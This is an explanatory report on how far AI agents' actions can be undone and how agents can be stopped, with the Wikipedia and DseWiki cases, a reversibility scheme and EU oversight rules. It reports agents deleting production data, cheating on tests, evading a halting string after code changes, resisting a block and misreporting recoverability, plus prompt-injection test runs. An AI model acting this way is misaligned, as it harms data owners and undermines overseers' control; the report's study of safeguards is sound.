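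Soft deletion works best if an agent can't skip the delay. In August 2026, a customer asked Railway to delete a volume immediately. An automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) said that nobody, including staff, could shorten the 48-hour delay. This inconvenienced the customer, but it also prevents an agent with the owner's full permissions from shortening the delay.

The delay covers only one way of losing data. In May 2026 a customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on Railway's forum, asking for help 20 minutes after a database command had deleted a business's bookings and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS rescue. A respondent replied that the cases were different because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid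 command, so Railway had nothing to restore unless the customer had set up backups. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting it and was trying to reconstruct the data from its internal log.

That same month, a respondent told muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, that the 48-hour period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. All three actions leave the business with an empty database, but whether it can recover depends on which command the agent used.

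Backups can also turn out to be missing. In *Database Recovery*, another customer, persone950, had switched on a feature for restoring a database to any chosen moment, then found that it contained no backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise by restoring a backup into a spare database, comparing its row count with the live database's, and noting how long the restore took and how old the backup was.

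The age of the backup determines how much work a restoration loses. Railway can make scheduled backups daily, weekly and monthly. It keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for a month. If nobody notices a fault for 10 days, every remaining daily backup contains it. The latest clean weekly backup may be up to 7 days older than the fault, so restoring it could erase up to 17 days of work. Restoring a backup on Railway also removes any newer backups, so someone who picks the wrong one may have fewer left.

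### Why exchanges let most erroneous trades stand

A stock trade always involves an outside party. If a faulty program buys shares from an investor who then spends the money on other shares, cancelling the first trade may leave the investor unable to pay for the second. US exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly erroneous, but only within limits set by their rules.

The exchanges set the price limit for cancelling trades from the flash crash of 6 May 2010 only after the crash. As the markets closed, officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. The SEC reported cancellations in 286 securities. Traders could not have known the limit during the crash, so someone who bought a share at half its earlier price could not tell whether they would be allowed to keep it.

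Regulators and exchanges then fixed the thresholds in advance. For a fault in a single stock, Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists them as follows:

| Share price | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Over $50 | 3% |

In a 2022 Federal Register filing, one exchange said these rules give investors greater certainty. Their disadvantage is that a trade just inside the threshold stands, even if it was an obvious mistake.

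Deadlines serve the same purpose, because the longer a trade stands, the more people rely on it. A firm has 30 minutes to request a review, according to CertFuel's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, a training guide for industry exams. For shares traded outside the exchanges, FINRA's *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities* requires an official who cancels a trade to do so before trading starts the next day. Those affected can normally appeal, unless so many trades are involved that the market needs a final decision immediately.

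The New York Stock Exchange applied these rules after Knight Capital's 2012 failure. It found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled some trades in only six of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reported that only trades at least 30% above or below a stock's opening price qualified for cancellation. This threshold was wider than the one for a single stock because the fault affected so many at once. Most of the affected stocks moved by less than 10%, so most of the trades stood.

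Knight wanted to cancel more of the trades, but the SEC refused, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from one firm's mistakes. Cancelling the trades would have moved some of Knight's loss to people who had traded with it in good faith.

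Exchanges have since relied less on cancellation. They now have price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices. In another Federal Register filing (2022), an exchange proposed limiting reviews during regular hours because the bands already provided similar protection.

### Five classes of action

Replit, PocketOS and Knight all learned only after the damage what they could recover. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting an agent's possible actions beforehand into five classes, numbered R0 to R4.

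| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | Nothing | Reading a private file | Act without asking |
| Restorable (R1) | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the operator |
| Compensable (R2) | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
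| Hard to recover (R3) | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can use an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible (R4) | Nothing can recall or offset it | Sending a confidential file to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action with several effects goes in the class of its least reversible effect, and an unrecognised action counts as irreversible. Except for disclosures, the operator can move an action to a lower class by arranging a backup, but the system must confirm the backup before each action. If the backup fails, the original class applies.

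The researchers applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting LLM agents to other software. They classed 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Among the 203 tools that change anything, irreversible ones were almost four times as common as restorable ones.

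### Can existing labels predict this?

Tools that use the protocol can already have labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes and could compare the two classifications for 481 tools. They differed for 118, about a quarter. The labels gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because the labels cannot express compensation.

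If a company required approval for anything compensable or worse, relying on the labels instead of the researchers' classes would change the treatment of 61 tools. Twenty tools that need approval under the researchers' classes would run without it, and 41 that don't need it under those classes would require it.

This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because the researchers' own classes are drafts made with help from AI. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools, were stricter for 67, and were more lenient for 6.

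The review doesn't show which ratings are correct either. For 139 of the tools, Sufi approved an AI's suggested ratings in batches. The match rate might be higher across all 536 tools, because the sample included every restorable and compensable tool, and these are probably harder to classify than tools that only read data.

The drafts classed 31 tools as restorable, all of them in the sample, but Sufi's final ratings put only 2 tools in that class, partly because people can interpret the conditions differently. If editing a shared document automatically notifies a client, the draft rating depends on whether someone can restore the document, regardless of the notification. A stricter reviewer would count the client as an outsider who has seen the change.

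A tool's name may also not be enough to determine whether its action can be undone. In the researchers' browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so no single class for "close tab" would be right for all three.

### Would the classes have stopped harmful actions?

To test the scheme, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the points at which their system would have paused to ask a person for approval. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained hidden malicious instructions.

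The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. Their system would have paused before all 29. A simple rule that pauses before every change but not before reading would have paused before 18. The other 11 were covered only because the system treats a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure. An agent can leak a password by including it in the address of a page it requests, which gives the password to whoever runs the site, even though the agent appears only to have read something.

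The researchers' system barely changed the number of interruptions in ordinary work, although they had expected it to reduce them. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times under the simple rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, 651 would have included at least one request.

Saving copies beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Asking only about the most severe actions reduced the number to 1,087 but caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

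The recordings show where the system would have asked a person for approval, but not whether the person would have answered correctly or what the agent would have tried after a refusal. A person who has approved dozens of harmless requests may approve a harmful one too.

### Agents that remember what they did

Recovery is more complicated if an agent carries information from one task to the next. Suppose an agent pays a bill and records the payment in its memory. If the operator restores an older copy of the memory to remove an unrelated mistake, the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repetition.

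*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It counts outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, among the things an operator may need to trace and repair. It finds that research concentrates much more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The finding covers only the selected research, so companies may have unpublished recovery tools. But it suggests that an operator shouldn't assume an agent can reverse what it has done outside its own memory.

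### What has to be in place before the agent acts

An operator can often know beforehand that an action is irreversible. For example, sending information to an outsider can never be undone. It is harder to know that an action is reversible, because that depends on backups, permissions and other people's behaviour, all of which can change. Safeguards therefore have to be ready before the agent starts.

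Backups should be stored where the agent's login can't reach them. Railway's guide recommends regularly exporting the database to separate storage, because only these exports survive the permanent deletion of a project. Without a separate copy, months of work can be lost at once. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a TV show's finished season.

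Soft deletion helps if someone notices the loss before the deletion becomes permanent. PocketOS would have noticed a missing live database well within 48 hours. But if people open an archive only once every 30 days and an agent deletes it at a random moment, the chance that anyone notices within 48 hours is about 1 in 15. Rarely used data therefore needs a longer delay before permanent deletion.

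A company can also delay messages and payments. If it holds an agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, someone can cancel a mistaken one before anyone outside the company reads it. Once the email is sent, the company can only apologise or send a correction.

Human approval is most useful for actions that a delay or a backup can't make safe, such as publishing private data or deleting the backups. Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent that can send the deletion command could probably supply the name too, so the text message is the better choice if the agent can't access the phone.

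## What changes when the agent can read the order to stop?

An LLM agent that can fill in a confirmation box can also read a complaint and answer it. In March 2026, one such agent, called TomWikiAssist, edited the English-language Wikipedia, and from late May a large group of such agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki, as a message board. Neither wiki had approved these agents, so the two cases are better evidence about how to stop an agent than about how approved agents behave.

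### What older bots could not do

If an editor writes "Please stop, you are removing live categories" on the category bot's talk page, the bot keeps going because its program never opens that page. If the bot has a stop page, replacing the word "run" with any other text would halt it, regardless of what the text means. The operator has to work out what is wrong, defend the edits or make the bot check categories more carefully, because the bot can't do any of this itself.

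In an LLM agent, a program collects text, such as the agent's task and the pages it has opened, and passes it to the model. The model proposes a step, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. If that text includes an editor's complaint about the agent removing categories, the complaint can influence the next step. The agent might stop removing them, or it might post a reply defending its edits and continue. The operator doesn't have to program either response and can't be sure beforehand which will occur.

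### How editors stopped TomWikiAssist

The account started editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). A blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* lists "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" as articles the agent wrote.

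The Wikipedian reported that the agent edited at about the pace of a person, so the usual limit of 20 edits a minute would not have affected it. A slow agent leaves fewer edits to reverse, but each one may take much longer to judge. If an agent writes 20 articles in a week and a volunteer needs half an hour to check each against its sources, the checking takes 10 hours, compared with 6.7 hours to revert the category bot's 2,400 bad edits.

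Volunteer patrollers, who review every new article, recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent replied that it ran on Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model work without supervision, and a similar notice soon appeared on its user page. Wikipedia's rules already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch.

An editor then posted a string of characters designed to halt agents built on Claude by triggering the model's safety features. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account.

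Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked the agent what its purpose had been. The editor posted the question on the account's talk page, which the agent could still edit. The agent replied at length the next day and named the person it said was its operator. Another editor posted the string again, but this time the agent kept writing.

The agent posted a complaint under a heading that included "Conduct concerns". It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and objected to an editor's use of "clanker", an insult for robots. It called the string harassment and the questions about the operator an attack on a private individual. The block prevented the agent from filing the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it there.

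The account then lost access to its talk page as well. Posts about the dispute appeared on the agent's blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A 12 March blog post conceded that the agent had not applied for approval and called the block "Fair", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

### Why the string failed the second time

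The editor named in the complaint searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered it between the two attempts. That change is the most likely reason the string stopped working, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. It is also slightly uncertain whether the string worked the first time, because the agent may have gone quiet for some other reason. Gizmodo reported that the string didn't work, but may have been referring only to the second attempt.

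The string was meant to act on the model directly, without persuading it. But it could work only if the agent's program, which the operator controlled, passed it to the model. The block would work whatever the operator changed, because Wikipedia's software would reject the account's edits to articles.

Even when such a string works, it has no effect on an agent that runs on another company's model, and it may halt a harmless Claude agent that happens to read the same page.

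### How much of the protest came from the agent?

Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, so the blog posts are weak evidence that the agent objected to the block without prompting.

Li (2026) found a similar problem on Moltbook, where posts by apparently rebellious agents had attracted worldwide attention. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent working by itself should post fairly regularly, and human intervention should make the timing less regular. Li measured the irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 28, 30 and 32 minutes give a ratio below 0.1, and gaps of 2, 5 and 113 minutes give one above 1.

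Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the active agents, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second, with the rest in between. Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent might also post irregularly because it was answering other agents. The study doesn't show who was behind TomWikiAssist's posts, but it gives a good reason not to assume that an agent's complaint was its own idea.

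Some Wikipedia editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was really an agent. One replied that editors should proceed the same way if it was a person pretending to be an agent. This is right for the block, because a block works equally well on a person and an agent.

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He also objected to the string and to editors' attempts to find out who ran the agent. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he told Nieman Lab he didn't see the big deal and accused the community of burying its head in the sand.

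His objection to the string has some merit, because the string might also affect other people's agents. The questions about the operator are easier to defend, because Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot's user page to identify its operator. Editors could not tell from the agent's reply whether the name it gave was correct, and publishing a person's name without their consent may break Wikipedia's rules. Jacobs could still have applied for approval after the block, and any delay to the missing articles did little harm.

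### How one moderator tried to clean up DseWiki

On DseWiki, a largely dormant wiki, the agents were harder to stop because there were so many of them and only one moderator was deleting their pages. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that researchers from a group called Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by agents there in late August 2026. The agents had been sharing answers and ways to cheat on tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote that OpenAI confirmed the incident after that report and described it as misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions.

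The first successful edit was on 24 May, and the moderator noticed spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made around 13,000 edits, according to TechSpot. That is about 1.3 a minute, far below the limit for a single Wikipedia bot. A busy wiki with hundreds of active volunteers might have coped with that rate, but DseWiki's moderator was deleting pages one by one in the evenings.

The agents detected the deletions and reacted to them. Business Today reported that over about five days in June, the moderator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents created around 400. At those rates, the backlog grew by about 1,500 pages.

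The edits stopped on 22 June, but the clean-up took another five weeks. Reports that the agents were active for about two months probably include the clean-up, since the edits lasted only 29 days. Altogether, the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages.

Read-only mode might have saved most of that work. On Wikipedia it shuts out many people, but few people were editing DseWiki, so closing it to edits for a week or two would have caused little disruption. This assumes that the moderator could change the setting or quickly reach someone who could.

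### Did OpenAI stop the agents?

According to Nolan, the activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses looked at the wiki. The Nightingale researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had discovered what the agents were doing and shut them down.

Other details complicate this account. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, and their sources said company officials had learned of it "weeks" before September. Someone at OpenAI may have stopped the agents in June without senior officials hearing about it, or the tests may have ended on their own. OpenAI's statement did not settle this because it gave no date for when the company learned of the incident.

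There is stronger evidence that deleting pages did not stop the agents. Shortly before the activity ended, they were still creating about four pages for every one the moderator deleted.

Stopping agents on one site may also leave them active on others. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found agents, seemingly built by OpenAI, taking unauthorised actions on a dozen more websites. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by October the Wikimedia Foundation had found unauthorised edits on its own wikis too.

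### Which stops held?

The two cases involved five ways of trying to stop agents or limit what they did:

| Measure | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| String aimed at Claude | The agent's program passing it to the model | Apparently worked once, then failed |
| Block on TomWikiAssist | Wikipedia's software | Ended its article edits but left its talk page open |
| Removal of talk-page access | Wikipedia's software | Ended its posts there, but others appeared elsewhere |
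| Deleting pages on DseWiki | One moderator's time | The agents created pages faster |
| Shutdown by OpenAI, if it happened | The operator | All the edits stopped |

The measures that the agent or its operator could undermine did worse than those the wiki enforced. Two cases are not many, but there is also a general reason to expect this result. An operator who wants an agent to continue can change the agent's code, as Jacobs apparently did, but can't change Wikipedia's.

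Even with a willing operator, an agent may ignore a genuine order to stop written on a page because it looks like an attack. Attackers hide instructions in web pages in the hope that agents will follow them, so developers have good reason to make agents distrust such instructions. If an agent stopped whenever it read an order to stop on a page, any vandal could halt it. TomWikiAssist's blog described the string as "a direct attempt to manipulate my responses", which is also a fair description of a malicious instruction. Careful reading won't always help the model tell the two apart, because an attacker can copy the wording of an administrator's notice.

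The operator can avoid this problem by having ordinary code check a protected stop page before every edit, as in an older bot, so that the model never has to decide whether the order is genuine. But the operator must also ensure that the model can't rewrite this code or edit the wiki by another route. If the agent can run any command on its operator's computer, it may be able to do both.

An enforced stop also has limits, because a blocked program may keep running. If the category bot's program kept running, it could only send edits that Wikipedia rejects, but an LLM agent may be able to do something else, such as post on another site.

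Only the operator, or a company that supplies the model or the computers it runs on, can stop such an agent everywhere at once. But people first have to know whom to ask. Seetharaman and Satter reported that, on DseWiki, researchers had to infer the agents' link to OpenAI from evidence such as their names and the server logs. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites where rogue agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that existing tools for managing agents were largely insufficient, and proposed shared systems around agents, including ways to link each one to the person or organisation responsible for it.

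Blocking the account before looking for the operator is therefore sensible. Sending the agent a message may still be worthwhile, as long as nobody delays the block to wait for a reply.

### How an agent that reads can help

An agent that can read and write can also be easier to deal with. When TomWikiAssist answered the patrollers, editors learned which model it used and that it worked without supervision. They could then choose a response without first proving that a program was making the edits. According to ForkLog, the editor who blocked the account thought it lucky that this agent had been so open about itself.

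Some models may also decline a task that breaks a site's rules. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* cites Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor, who said Claude has sometimes refused to write a Wikipedia article because of the site's policies. Lebleu thought such refusals might deter people who don't know the technology well, but noted that others could modify open-weight models to remove the restriction. TomWikiAssist ran on Claude, so the refusals are not reliable.

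An agent could also help after a fault. Suppose an LLM agent does the category bot's job and an editor asks why it removed the Portuguese village from its category. Unlike an older bot, the agent could look up the category, find that it still exists, and list every other article where it made the same mistake.

No agent on either wiki repaired damage this way, so the benefit is still only a possibility. People would also have to check what the agent told them. TomWikiAssist wrote on its blog that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but the account had started only in the first week of March. Replit's agent made a more serious error when it said that nobody could restore the deleted database.

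The safest arrangement may be to keep the agent blocked from editing articles but let it answer questions on its talk page. It could post a list of its suspected errors there. Editors could check the list against its contributions before reversing anything, which would also let them find errors the agent missed.

But talking to an agent takes up volunteers' time. A model can write a 1,000-word reply in less than a minute, and if 20 editors each spend four minutes reading it, they lose 80 minutes in total. The Wikipedian judged that TomWikiAssist caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. Once the exchange no longer helps anyone find or repair errors, editors have little reason to leave the talk page open.

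Other agents may not be as forthcoming. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind, for making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing without any public dispute, and it was also blocked.

### What Wikipedia's rules now say about AI agents

On 20 March 2026, two weeks after patrollers flagged TomWikiAssist, the English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on text from large language models (LLMs). It prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", whereas the previous version covered only articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support was overwhelming, according to Reporters' Lab.

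There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help with translation. The first exception requires a person to review the suggestions, so it doesn't cover an agent that saves its own changes.

The older bot policy requires approval for any agent that edits without a person deciding each change, whichever model it uses. The new guideline also restricts what an agent may write. An operator could presumably still seek approval for an agent that only removes deleted categories from pages, since it would not generate article text. Approving a bot to write articles would conflict with the guideline.

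Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that received more than 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing covered agents. Others replied that an agent can work as slowly as a person and still cause concern. A slow agent without approval still breaks the bot policy, but checks for rapid editing won't detect it.

In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales took a position similar to the guideline's, saying that Wikipedia did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said that newer models invented fewer facts, but that the problem was still "very, very bad". The guideline applies only to the English Wikipedia, and editors of other language versions are still discussing their own rules. Volunteers, not the Wikimedia Foundation, set these rules.

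The guideline's effect is hard to measure. Lebleu worked with Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text. IBTimes UK reported that the software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu said that the new rules might explain the fall, but that models might also be improving faster than the detection tools. The figures include text that people pasted from chatbots, so they don't show how many agents are editing.

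Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning may stop a newcomer who doesn't know the rule, but an agent that sends its edits straight to the wiki's servers would probably never see it. Finding such an agent still depends largely on volunteers who read its edits and notice something wrong.

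## Who may order a stop, and who must repair the damage?

The volunteer who notices a faulty agent may not have the power to stop it, and whoever stops it doesn't have to repair its edits. On Wikipedia, different people do these jobs. The table shows what each of them could do about the category bot.

| Decision | Who can make it | How others can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the bot at an open stop page | Any editor | Ask that editor or the operator to switch it back on |
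| Block the bot | Any administrator | Ask other administrators to review the block |
| Withdraw its approval | The Bot Approvals Group, after a public discussion | Appeal on the bots noticeboard |
| Sanction the operator | The community or the Arbitration Committee | Appeal through the dispute process |
| Repair the articles | The operator must, and any editor may help | Discuss the repairs on a talk page |

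### What the operator owes

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for repairing any damage caused by a bot that "operates incorrectly". If the category bot has damaged 2,400 articles, its operator must either spend about 6.7 hours reverting the edits or provide a program that does it. The operator stays responsible even if other people can switch the bot on and off, so if an editor restarts it too early, the operator must repair the new errors too.

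The policy sets no deadline for repairs, and it is unclear whether the duty to repair applies when a bot did exactly what its approval allowed. For example, ClueBot II did not malfunction when it created its asteroid articles, but other editors had to clean them up.

Operators must also answer questions promptly and politely as a condition of running a bot. They should reply from their own accounts, not the bot's. This matters more for an LLM agent, which could otherwise answer complaints while its operator ignored them. An agent would probably need specific permission to list its own errors on its talk page.

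The Bot Approvals Group can judge a bot's task but has no authority over its operator's conduct. Suppose the category bot's operator repairs the code but insults everyone who complained. The group's members can mediate disputes about the bot's task, but complaints about the insults go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process. The argument about Yobot's operator reached the Arbitration Committee through that process.

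### Stricter rules for bots with administrator rights

A bot with administrator rights can do things that most editors can't reverse, such as deleting an article. The operator must shut such a bot down at the first sign of a fault, and under the policy, neglecting the bot counts as misuse of an administrator's tools.

The operator can keep the bot's code private, but must show it to any administrator or member of the approvals group who asks. This lets someone else look for the fault if the operator is slow to find it. If an operator loses administrator rights, the bot loses its administrator rights at the same time, unless the operator resigned in uncontroversial circumstances.

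These bots also face an extra check before they start. The community discusses whether it wants the task done, and then the approvals group examines the code. The bureaucrat who grants the rights checks that enough people knew about the discussion and agreed.

### Challenging a block or an approval

Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, as of April 2024, administrators must be able to justify a block with evidence that other administrators can see. They must not block anyone they are in a content dispute with. An administrator who had argued against Yobot's changes to Greek letters, for example, should have asked a colleague to decide whether to block the bot.

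Editors who think a block was improper can request a review on a page called Administrative action review. An administrator who expects objections can report the block on a noticeboard and invite others to check it. The bot can stay blocked during the discussion, which does little harm if its work can wait.

The operator shouldn't evade the block by continuing the task from another account. If they do, anyone may revert those edits without giving a further reason, and the usual limit on repeated reverts doesn't apply.

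Disputes over approvals go to the bots noticeboard. An operator can appeal a refusal there, and an editor can ask for a review of an existing approval. The result may be a compromise, such as letting the category bot continue if it edits more slowly.

### Should many people be able to stop an agent?

The main argument for giving many people a stop control is that someone is more likely to be available. Suppose each person who can stop a bot is at their computer 5% of the time, or 72 minutes a day, and their schedules are unrelated.

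| People who can stop the bot | Chance that at least one is available |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Coverage would be worse if most of the people who can order a stop lived in the same time zone. The time of day matters. According to a 2008 complaint on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, nobody caught a malfunctioning bot until an editor checked their watchlist in the morning.

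The argument against letting many people stop a bot is that more people will make more mistakes. If 1,000 editors can stop a bot and each does so wrongly once in ten years, there will be 100 mistaken stops a year. The harm depends on how long each stop lasts. If someone restarts the bot within an hour, it loses about 1% of its running time. If only the operator can restart it and takes 12 hours on average, it loses about 14%.

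Later review therefore works well against honest mistakes if it is quick. A stop page helps because its history shows who changed it and when, so other editors know whom to ask.

Review works less well against hostile stops. A vandal could switch off ClueBot NG, damage a hundred articles and leave before anyone checked the page. Full protection of the stop page prevents this, but then only administrators can use the page, and they can already block the bot. Semi-protection is a better compromise for most bots because it shuts out unregistered users and very new accounts but still lets thousands of experienced editors use the page.

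On an ordinary stop page, anyone who can stop the bot can also restart it, so two editors could keep reversing each other while the bot damaged more articles. For the category bot, it makes sense to let almost anyone order a stop but let only the operator or an uninvolved administrator restart it. ClueBot NG needs a faster restart process, because vandalism stays up longer while it is off.

### What Article 14 requires

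European law gives the stop control to far fewer people. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires in Article 14 that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems. The amended text, which the European Commission publishes in an official online copy titled *Article 14*, provides for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The stop button is for the people assigned to oversee the system, so this article gives members of the public no right to press it.

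Suppose a company uses an LLM agent to sort job applications, and the agent starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree. The staff overseeing it must be able to notice the problem, halt the agent and override or reverse its decisions. In a safe state, waiting applications might stay in the queue for a person instead of expiring. The staff could reinstate a rejected applicant, but someone else may already have the job. The article does not require the provider to build a tool that undoes everything the agent has done.

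These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the law does not set a maximum time to stop. The EU's kill switch rules for algorithmic trading are much more specific.

### Which systems it covers, and from when

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. The category bot does none of these. Neither did the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, although the agent could do a great deal of damage.

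The requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

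The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the difficulties to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could put a recruitment agent into use in November 2027 and keep running it without meeting Article 14, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. That may be difficult with LLM agents, since companies often replace the underlying model. A new model might count as a significant change, in which case the agent could need a stop button.

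### When a company must report an incident

Article 55 of the Act already applies to the companies behind many LLM agents. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires them to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

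The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing one is not an admission of fault, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

On 7 September 2026, three days after journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier did not say when the report arrived, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* also quotes him confirming its receipt.

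Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the incident on the German site. Regnier's confirmation is stronger evidence, because he spoke on the record for the office that receives the reports. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report it before the press did. The agents had stopped using the site by early July, so if OpenAI reported only after the news broke, the Commission heard about it at least two months after the activity ended.

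Nolan gave deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, but the duty quoted from Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines probably come from the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed.

It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a formal report. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried in May to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI responded that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the matter. Companies have some reason to play down an incident if they must first judge for themselves whether it was serious.

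Some lawyers also argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agrees the rules don't apply during tests, but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's view makes sense for a site like DseWiki, since the moderator had the same pages to delete whether or not the model was for sale. But the companies could challenge that view in court.

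A company can't fulfil even a clear duty if it doesn't know what happened. In November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The EU commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing and that her staff had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

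### Can a regulator stop an agent?

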